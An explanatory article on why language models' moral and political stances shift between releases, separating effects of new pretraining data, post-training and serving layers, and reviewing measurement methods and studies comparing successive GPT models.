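# How language models' moral and political stances change between versions, and whether new data or new post-training causes it

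## What changes between two releases of a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer fits billions of numbers, called weights, to a very large body of writing, then trains the model further to answer questions as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on models of this kind. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), hundreds of millions of people get political answers from them. Developers replace these models often, sometimes several times a year, and the new model sometimes answers a question about abortion or immigration differently from the old one.

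A newer model's moral and political stances may differ from its predecessor's because it learned from newer text, and what people write about these subjects changes. The developer may also have revised the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The distinction matters because in the first case the model follows a shift in public writing, while in the second the company changed something, on purpose or by accident. The two causes are hard to tell apart because of how developers build and serve models.

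### From text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, and some sense of who says what about taxes or the death penalty. The *training cutoff* is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's most capable model, gives 30 April 2026. A model's knowledge of a particular subject can stop earlier (its effective cutoff), so Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff", though both are June 2026 for this model.

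Most companies publish little about what happens in between. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, publishes nearly everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each training stage and its data. The team first trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls and academic PDFs. It then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and after that used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to teach them to handle long documents. Midtraining is still next-token prediction, but on better-filtered text. (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 10 percent of the computation; the token counts imply less than 2 percent.) The team also mixed instructions and worked-out reasoning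 into the midtraining text to prepare the models for later stages, so learning from the world's writing and learning to be an assistant already overlap a little at this point.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which one cannot yet interview. Timoneda gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is called *post-training*.

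The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer shows the model prompts paired with good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for a model to follow instructions it had never seen. Preference optimization comes next. In the classic version, the model writes between four and nine answers to each prompt, and human annotators rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and the developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes less computation because it uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Some developers also use another language model to rank the answers. Olmo 3 has a further stage of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where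 a program can check the answer.

Post-training requires political judgments that pretraining does not. Somebody has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and when the assistant should decline to take a side. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own as a "constitution". Annotators apply such rules along with their own sense of what a good answer looks like.

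Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. According to the inventory in Ceron and colleagues, the main pretraining corpus of the smaller Olmo 3 model takes up 4.05 terabytes, while the SFT examples take up 3 gigabytes and the preference data 810 megabytes, together roughly a thousandth of the total. These sizes are a poor guide to which stage has more influence on a stance, but they do suggest that post-training is easier to redo. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

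### Releases, snapshots and chatbots

A *release* is a model version that a developer makes available under its own name or date. A *snapshot* is a release fixed under a dated identifier so that researchers can, in principle, query it again unchanged, though the date has recently become optional. Anthropic used to include the date in its identifiers (claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929) but has omitted it since the 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the shorter name still refers to one fixed set of weights.

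An alias can point to different models over time. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company redirects its aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of a release. OpenAI offers developers the alias "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and its *Changelog* lists new snapshots behind that alias on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. A researcher who gave "chat-latest" a questionnaire in early May and again in late August therefore tested two different models.

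When people say that "ChatGPT" has changed its mind, most mean the chatbot product, which includes a *serving layer* between the model's weights and the user. This layer consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), a router that chooses which model answers, filters, and often web search, which brings in current text whatever the training cutoff was. Developers change this layer without a new release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new system prompt for the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026, and three adjustments within a month to how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers, one of which reversed an accidental cut. Changes to routing can be more drastic. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics.

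On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports its test of political even-handedness separately for the model that outside programmers access directly, with no added instructions, and for the claude.ai product, where a system prompt applies. Anthropic promises that the weights behind each model identifier stay constant, but warns that even a fixed snapshot can occasionally show minor differences in behavior after changes to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities).

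### What a new release brings, and what outsiders can see of it

A developer can change the training text, the post-training and the serving layer together in a new release, and often has reason to. The version number is a poor guide to which of them changed. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training cutoff moved from August 2025 to January 2026 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and stayed there for Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 also has the January 2026 cutoff, but Fable 5.1, whose name suggests a minor revision, has a cutoff five months later. Even when the cutoff stays the same, the base model may have changed, because a developer can filter or mix the same text differently.

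An outsider can see a model's release date, its stated training cutoff, some of the rules the developer hopes it will follow, and its answers. Anthropic describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in the same two sentences, which mention pretraining on large, diverse datasets and then substantial post-training. They don't show whether the training method changed since the previous generation. Such limited disclosure is fairly typical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though part of the fall may be due to new companies and criteria in the index.

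Developers who let anyone download their models' weights do not disclose much more about the pretraining text than those who don't. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open models and model groups against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Only three of the 41 met the criterion for disclosing what kinds of text make up the corpus, and all three belong to the fully open minority. In 24 comparisons of an entry with its predecessor, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's first Llama report named its sources and the proportion of each, but the later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown. For most pairs of releases, outsiders therefore have almost nothing besides two dates from which to work out how the pretraining text changed.

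There are exceptions, and much of what anyone can establish on this question depends on them. Olmo 3 is one, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another, a pair of models whose training data can all be downloaded, along with a saved copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came out of a longer run of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think 32B, so the pretraining text cannot account for any difference between those two releases.

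### One number, several causes

A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Write the stance that a system expresses on some question as S(d, p, k), where d is the pretraining data (midtraining included), p the post-training and k the serving layer. Let S be a score from −1 for firm opposition to 1 for firm support. Anyone who compares an old release with a new one observes

S(d1, p1, k1) − S(d0, p0, k0)

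and this is a single number. On paper it splits into three parts:

[S(d1, p0, k0) − S(d0, p0, k0)] + [S(d1, p1, k0) − S(d1, p0, k0)] + [S(d1, p1, k1) − S(d1, p1, k0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new data, the second is the effect of the new post-training, and the third is the effect of the new serving layer. The middle terms cancel, so the brackets sum exactly to the total change. But those terms describe systems that the developer never released and probably never built, such as a model trained on the new data with the old post-training. The split also depends on the order of the changes. If the post-training is changed before the data, each bracket may differ, because the effect of a post-training recipe can depend on the base model.

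In a hypothetical comparison with the serving layer held fixed, the old release scores 0.10 and the new one 0.40. This comparison alone would leave much open about what caused the difference.

| What is really going on | Old data, old post-training | New data, old post-training | Old data, new post-training | New data, new post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
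| Post-training alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only the combination | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An outsider sees only the first and last columns of figures, which are identical in every row. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behavior. To fill in the middle columns, researchers need a crossed design, an experiment that trains a model on every combination of data and post-training. Otherwise, they have to look for the side effects that each explanation predicts.

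### What each explanation predicts

If newer text causes the change, stances should shift only on subjects where people's writing changed between the two cutoffs, for example after a war or a court ruling, and they should shift in the same direction as the writing. The base models should show the same shift, since they have not been post-trained. Newer text cannot explain a difference between two releases whose pretraining data ends on the same date.

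Comparing base models is the best way to separate the effects of new data from those of new post-training, but it has limits. A difference between two base models shows that the pretraining data changed, but not that the age of the text caused the difference. A developer who drops a source or tightens a filter also changes the data, and the effects need not reflect recent events. Anthropic also lists synthetic text from other models among its training data. Those models may have had post-training of their own, so a new model's pretraining data could carry some effects of earlier post-training. Many developers also keep their base models private, including some that publish the finished assistant's weights. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model.

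If post-training is the cause, stances can change while the base model stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three lines of models trained from the smaller Olmo 3 base model: one optimized for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning without SFT. Because they share a base model, a difference in stance between them cannot come from pretraining data. A revised post-training rule about contested topics should also affect many subjects at once, including those on which nobody wrote anything new.

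The *answer rate*, the share of questions on which the model takes a position, may also change, because developers use post-training to teach a model when to decline. If a new release simply stops answering the questions on which its predecessor leaned left, it will look less left-leaning on average, even though it has reversed none of its answers.

Ceron and colleagues hypothesize that a model's stances come mainly from pretraining and that post-training mostly refines them, unless the developer deliberately aligns the model in some direction. If that is right, routine post-training should leave stances close to the base model's, and a large shift when the base model has not changed would suggest deliberate alignment. If the base model's stances have also shifted, it is harder to conclude that pretraining alone caused the change, because the new post-training may have amplified the shift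 or cancelled part of it.

A change in the serving layer should make the chatbot's answers differ from the bare model's, or make them shift on a particular day while the snapshot behind the product stays the same.

Two other possible causes fall outside S(d, p, k). One is model size. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, with Sol for the hardest work and Terra and Luna as cheaper versions. Comparing last year's large model with this year's small one doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes. If size is responsible, large and small models from the same release should differ in the same way as the two releases do. This check is imprecise because models in the same release can differ in more than size. The two sizes of Olmo 3 had different amounts of long-document training, and the Allen Institute published separate post-training datasets for the two Think models.

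The other possible cause is a change in how the models were tested. A researcher may have reworded the questions between the two rounds, but the test settings can also change while the questions stay the same. OpenAI made "medium" the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.5, so a script that doesn't set the effort may get more or less reasoning than it got from an earlier model. Users of Claude Opus 4.1 cannot specify both temperature and top_p, the usual controls on randomness, so a study that fixed both for earlier models could not repeat its procedure on this one. If measurement is the cause, the gap should close when researchers ask both releases the same questions under the same settings, provided that the older release is still available.

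## How stances are measured and when a difference counts as a change

Researchers need to establish that a new release answers differently from the old one before they can explain why. They ask both releases the same questions, convert the answers to numbers and calculate the difference. The result depends on the questions, the answer format and how refusals are treated. An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question.

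### The questions

Many studies take their questions from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Thousands of Americans typically answered each poll, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of the US public as a whole or of any of 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA covers other countries, with questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*). The World Values Survey has run seven waves since 1981 and repeats many of its questions, so researchers can also compare a model with the public in different years. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in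 *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found 75 opinion questions shared by the last three waves.

OpinionQA leaves refusals out of its main score. When "Refused" is an option, Santurkar and colleagues calculate the model's distribution over the other options and compare refusal rates separately. A model that nearly always refuses can therefore still score well on its other answers.

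The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on a public website, has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent answers each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, and the site converts the answers into a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test has no neutral option, so a model that declines or argues both sides has given an invalid answer.

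Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, criticise the Political Compass Test because its makers have documented little about how they developed or pretested it, and because it includes a proposition about astrology. The test also may not measure what its axes are named after. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave it to 26 models together with two other political tests. Its social axis barely correlated with another test's scale for state authority (0.05), but correlated fairly strongly and negatively with that test's scale for cultural progressivism (−0.64). A release that scores as more "authoritarian" than the last one may therefore only have become more traditional about sex and religion.

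*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, but grants that it misses much of what a model would say in its own words. The defense is reasonable if the goal is only to learn whether two releases differ, because a biased test can still register a change as long as the bias is the same for both. It is doubtful that the bias is the same, since a newer release may react differently when required to pick a side.

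Early studies of language models borrowed two existing tools for measuring moral stances, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and vignettes, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). In the questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations such as suffering, unfairness or disrespect for authority are to right and wrong, and researchers average the ratings into separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A vignette describes a short situation, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and the respondent makes a choice or gives a rating. Neither tool has a rule for scoring a model's refusal to answer, so researchers have to drop the item or fill in a value.

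For their own study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took longer and messier dilemmas from a Reddit forum, using 2,939 posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. A fifth category, "no verdict", kept refusals in the data.

Finally, a researcher can ask an open question and have another model score the free text. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers as "agree", "disagree" or "neither", with refusals under "neither", and its labels matched human ones in 99 or 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Their prompts had asked for a clear stance, which makes labeling easy. Unprompted moral advice is harder to label. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two human annotators chose the same category, out of five, for only 66 percent of such answers. Faulborn and colleagues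 discarded about a third of answers because their classifier was less than 90 percent confident in its labels. Such a filter will remove more answers from a new release if it writes vaguer answers than the old one. Both releases also need the same scoring model, or an upgrade to the scorer will look like a change in the model under test.

### A score for agreement with the public

Poll questions produce distributions, such as 40 percent for one option and 30 percent for the next. To compare a model's distribution with the public's, Santurkar and colleagues define an *alignment score*. For a single question it is

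1 − WD/(N − 1)

where N is the number of options and WD is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answer options, which simpler measures ignore. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", the distance is smaller for a model that answers "a fair amount" than for one that answers "not at all". A final option such as "neither" doesn't fit the order, so Santurkar and colleagues give it the average position of the others.

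Suppose people's answers to a four-option question are distributed (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and a model's are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The easiest way to find WD is to compare the running totals of each distribution from the left. The first three totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for people and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the model. The gaps between them are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. WD is the sum of these gaps, 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67.

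That number may seem high for a model whose opinions are the mirror image of the public's. Comparing two other invented models with the same public shows how to interpret it.

| Model's answers | WD | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the public's answers reversed | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), always the public's favorite option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), no preference at all | 0.5 | 0.83 |

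The score is designed to measure how close a model's answers are to a population's, and it doesn't show the direction in which they differ. A model that always picks the most popular answer scores no better than the one with reversed opinions, and a model that picks every answer equally often scores higher than both. A release could therefore move from one side of public opinion to the other and keep its score, or lose several points only because it gives its most common answer more consistently. To find out whether two releases differ, it is better to calculate the distance between their answer distributions and report which way the average answer moved.

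### Getting a distribution out of a model

Santurkar and colleagues read the model's distribution over answers from its token probabilities. They stop the prompt where the answer letter would come, look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescale them to sum to one. This works only if the developer reveals the probabilities. A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write down a percentage for each answer.

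These methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister and colleagues asked models to reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. GPT-4's error was 0.55 when measured by token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess had an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess by the first method and better by the other two. Token probabilities were inaccurate even for a coin flip where the prompt stated the chance of heads. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar problem. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), separate answers clustered on the most likely option, often with little or no variation.

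On these grounds, Liu and colleagues chose stated percentages to represent the models' opinions. But accuracy about other people's opinions is a strange criterion for a method meant to measure the model's own stance. A model trained on newer polls may state newer percentages while still giving the same answer to a user who asks about abortion. This confusion is serious when studying whether new text changes stances, because new text should update a model's knowledge of public opinion. Repeated answers are closer to what users see. Whichever method researchers choose, they must use it for both the old release and the new one.

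### How far the instrument moves the result

In early 2024, Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, 10 of which used a prompt that forced the model to choose an option. They then gave the test to ten models from 2023 without forcing a choice. Four of the models, three of them versions of GPT, never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so for 76 percent of the propositions. In 95 percent of a sample of the answers that didn't pick an option, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion.

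Next, they asked two of the models to write texts, such as blog posts and opinion pieces, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when answering multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. A Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Most of the changes on economic questions were from left to right, though this may only reflect a general tendency to disagree more in free text.

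Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election. All these models are obsolete, so the numbers don't describe current models, but an old study that used one wording still can't serve as the baseline for a new study that uses another.

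A model's measured stance depends on the content of the questions as well as their format. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 answers from 11 models (89 statements in 30 prompt versions, three times each) to compare the Political Compass with political items from the World Values Survey. GPT-3.5 scored considerably further left on the Compass than on the survey items. The two instruments ranked the models in roughly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. Framing alone can produce a difference. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who are able to work but refuse to "should not expect society's support" and that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

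The gap can be even wider between opinions on principles and votes on actual laws. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then had eight of the models vote on 48 Swiss referenda after reading the government's summary of each. On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. On the referenda, most of the eight agreed most with center and center-right parties.

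The study found no sign that a model's questionnaire position predicts its votes, but it tested only eight models, too few to show much either way. The questionnaire also had four answer options and the referenda two, and Barmettler concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real difference in behavior. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals, about equally often on progressive and conservative ones. A study whose proposals mostly came from the left would have recorded this tendency to vote No as conservatism. If a later release lost the tendency, the same study would report a move to the left.

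Sakhawat and colleagues gave each test to each of 26 models ten times. On most scales, over 90 percent of the variation in scores was between models rather than between runs of the same model, so large differences between models recur when the tests are repeated. But the models came from many developers, and two successive releases from one developer may score much closer together. Repeating a fixed prompt also doesn't show how a different wording would affect the scores.

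### The noise floor

Because of random sampling, the same snapshot can give different answers to the same question. The *noise floor* is the size of the difference that appears when nothing has changed. Researchers measure it by asking the old release the same questions again. A difference between releases is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the noise floor. Deployed chatbots have further sources of noise in their serving layer, which later sections cover.

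van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured a floor for moral verdicts by judging each dilemma three times with the same prompt. GPT-4.1 failed to give three identical verdicts in 3.9 percent of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 6.2 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 13.4 percent. If 10 percent of verdicts differed between two releases, this would be worth investigating in a model as steady as GPT-4.1 and would mean little in one like DeepSeek V3.

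They then altered the dilemmas without changing the moral conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing the location or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which they describe as largely within the noise. That description fits the average but not GPT-4.1, whose 7.3 percent flip rate is nearly twice its own noise floor. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 percent of verdicts.

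Changes to the instructions had still larger effects. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's. When the researchers removed the instructions and showed only the dilemma, just over half of all verdicts changed. These figures somewhat overstate the typical effect, because the sample had equal numbers of each verdict and so contained more of the ambiguous dilemmas, whose verdicts change easily. Even so, a researcher who moved the instructions between two rounds of testing could produce an apparent change far above the floor.

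Setting the temperature to zero makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, but this can exaggerate small differences between versions. If one release would support a policy with probability 0.51 and the next with probability 0.49, they will seem to hold opposite views.

A noise floor should therefore include variation from prompt wording as well as from chance. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) adds the spread of a model's answers across random seeds to the spread across equivalent prompts, then divides the sum by the spread between models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of ten survey questions. To compare two releases, a researcher could divide by the gap between them instead, which will often be smaller than the spread across many models. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*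 (2026) similarly advises against treating a single political or value answer as a stable belief unless it stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

Measurement noise is especially high for base models, which could best show the effect of new pretraining data. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, the smallest Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing under one wording and strongly right-wing under another. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers to each of its vignettes and found that base models gave many more invalid answers than tuned models, and that their valid answers varied more. The tuned models varied less than people do. A study would therefore need many wordings to detect a shift between two base models, unless the shift was large.

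### Why repeated answers are not independent

Asking each question many times reduces the noise from sampling, but counting every repeat as a new piece of evidence makes small differences look certain.

Suppose that a researcher gives two releases a test with 62 items and scores each answer from −1 to 1. The new release is on average 0.05 further to the right. The shift varies from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.25, because the model moved right on some items, left on others and not at all on many. The standard error of the average shift, which indicates how much it would vary with a different set of similar items, is

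0.25/√62 = 0.032

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.01 to 0.11. It includes zero, so the data don't show a general shift.

Now suppose the researcher asks each item 50 times and treats the results as 3,100 independent answers. The standard error falls to 0.25/√3,100, or 0.0045, which puts the shift 11 standard errors from zero, and the researcher wrongly reports a change. Asking about rent control 50 times gives a more precise estimate of the model's answer on rent control, but no information about its answer on prisons.

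Dividing the apparent sample size by the *design effect* gives the effective sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the design effect as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of answers per group and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike the answers within a group are. If a model repeats itself exactly across 50 answers per group, ICC is 1 and the design effect is 50, so the 3,100 answers provide only as much information as 62 independent ones. If the repeats vary, they provide somewhat more, but never enough to replace new items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such groups, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, accounts for them by resampling whole groups instead of single answers. Paraphrases of an item belong in the same group as the original.

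Items can also be grouped by subject. If the new release changed only on immigration, ten questions about immigration are not ten independent signs of a general shift. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared models ranked next to each other on a knowledge test and found a median design effect of about 1.9 from subject groups, but 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mainly from a few subjects.

Repeats are enough to support the narrower claim that the new release answers these particular 62 sentences differently. The standard error for that claim should come from the variation among repeats of the same item. A claim about political stances in general requires more items. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a study needs about 200 items for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05, over three times as many as the Political Compass has.

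### When fewer answers look like moderation

The way a study scores questions on which a model takes no side affects how much a lower answer rate distorts a comparison. Faulborn and colleagues score a model's reaction to statements from one side of politics as (A − D)/(A + D + N), where A, D and N are the numbers of statements the model agrees with, disagrees with and stays neutral on. Neutral answers increase only the denominator, so they pull the score towards zero.

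In a hypothetical example, an old release agrees with 60 of 100 left-wing statements, disagrees with 20 and takes no side on 20. Its successor reverses none of these answers but takes a side less often. If it drops half of the agreements and half of the disagreements, it agrees with 30 statements and disagrees with 10. If it drops only half of the agreements, it agrees with 30 and disagrees with 20.

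| | Agrees | Disagrees | Takes no side | Score, all statements | Score, answered statements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| New release, withholds both kinds of answer | 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| New release, withholds only agreements | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Leaving out the neutral answers corrects the score in the first version, but in the second version the release still seems to have moved towards the center. Filling in a neutral value for missing answers amounts to counting them as neutral. Barmettler did this on the Smartvote questionnaire, but he excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and checked that his main result held with other fill-in values.

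Refusals can distort results in other directions too. On the Swiss referenda, Mistral's model refused 42 percent of the proposals in Romansh, the smallest national language, and voted Yes on 82 percent of the rest. If the refusals counted as No, its share of Yes votes would be about 48 percent. The refusal rate also depends on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the German referendum questions when the prompt included only a summary, and 13 percent when it included the full official text with arguments on both sides.

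A better comparison uses only the statements on which both releases took a side, and reports the answer rate alongside the result. In both versions of the invented example, this gives a change of exactly zero. It can't show how the new release would have responded to the statements it now avoids, which may well be the contested ones where its developer had the most reason to intervene.

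## Political questionnaires put to successive releases

The most direct way to find out whether a new release has different politics is to ask it the same questions as its predecessor. For *The politics of AI*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, did this in mid-April 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. They gave ChatGPT a series of assertions, using GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, and told it to consider only facts and to reply "Support" or "Not support". They worded each assertion in two opposite forms, for example that access to abortion should or should not be a woman's right, and asked everything three times.

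GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answers on eight of the nine pairs of opposing statements that Brookings printed. Both supported abortion access, single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on high incomes. On three pairs, including one about universal basic income, both models replied "Not support" to each statement. They differed only on the SAT, the American college admissions test. GPT-3.5 supported the statement that using it is racially discriminatory, while GPT-4 supported neither that statement nor its denial. GPT-4 had dropped the left-leaning answer without adopting the right-leaning one, but a tester who asked only about the first statement would have recorded a move to the right.

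Three repetitions are too few to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The researchers also tested a chatbot that could change between tests, rather than a fixed snapshot of a model. For example, ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump in mid-April but wrote one in early May. Later studies dealt with both problems.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave snapshots of the two models the Political Compass Test 100 times each. The researchers also assigned each model four political roles, one for each quadrant of the compass, and repeated the test 100 times per role. Both models also took a Big Five personality questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

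With no role assigned, both models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant. GPT-4 was a little closer to the center, but the researchers considered the reduction negligible, even though some of the differences between the models were statistically significant. The two judgments are compatible, and the statistical test they used shows why. The Brunner-Munzel test estimates

p = P(X < Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

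where X is the score from a random run of the old model and Y the score from a random run of the new one. If neither model tends to score higher, p is 0.5. The test doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or to vary equally in both models, which suits language models, since some repeat themselves much more than others. But p measures how rarely the two sets of scores overlap, and says little about how far apart they are. Suppose every run of the old model scores between −5.4 and −5.2 on the economic axis and every run of the new one between −5.1 and −4.9. Then p is 1, the most extreme value possible, although the models are only about 0.3 apart on an axis that runs from −10 to 10.

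The models differed more in how they played roles. Of the two, only GPT-4 had an average position in the assigned quadrant for all four roles. A short instruction can move GPT-4 almost anywhere on the chart, so its default position describes it less completely than GPT-3.5's does.

The same group later added two newer models in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026), which compares GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using about 4,000 generated answers. They present the comparison as an example of a general procedure for tracking bias. A researcher fixes each version by its dated identifier, puts position statements to it under several prompts, and then statistically estimates each version's absolute bias separately from the drift between versions. Separating the two is useful because how far a version has drifted from its predecessor doesn't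 determine how biased it is. They also suggest checking whether scores on different questionnaires correlate, and how much an assigned role changes the results.

They found clear political shifts between versions, with the newer models appearing less left-leaning. RC Trust, a research center that one of the authors helped to found, gives a more cautious account in *Tracking AI bias as language models evolve* (2026), which says that "some newer versions" appear "somewhat less strongly aligned" with certain positions. This wording fits the 2024 result better. If the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was negligible, most of the shift presumably came with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 rather than through a steady move towards the center.

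Aksoy and colleagues report that the newer models still mimic progressive personality profiles, although their political answers have become less progressive. In people, openness to new experience tends to go with progressive views, so one might expect these models to have become less open as well. That they didn't may mean that the change was fairly specific to politics. Another possible explanation is that developers train assistants to be curious and considerate, and a model with this training will probably agree that it has these traits however it answers political questions.

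Studies also disagree about how much changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was strongly biased and GPT-4 fairly close to the center, a much larger difference than the 2024 study found. Some of this disagreement may come from how neutral answers are treated. Faulborn and colleagues' score counts them, while the Political Compass doesn't allow them. If GPT-4 was more reluctant than GPT-3.5 to take sides, this would look like a large move to the center in Faulborn and colleagues' score but would hardly show on the Political Compass.

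### Studies that find a move to the left

*POW* (2025), short for "Political Overton Windows", reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It measured the default positions of many models and the range of positions they would express. It reports that earlier models tended to be left-leaning but fairly central, while later models from most providers were much further left and more liberal. GPT-5 mini had the second most left-liberal default of all the models, at −6.2 on the economic axis and −6.3 on the social axis.

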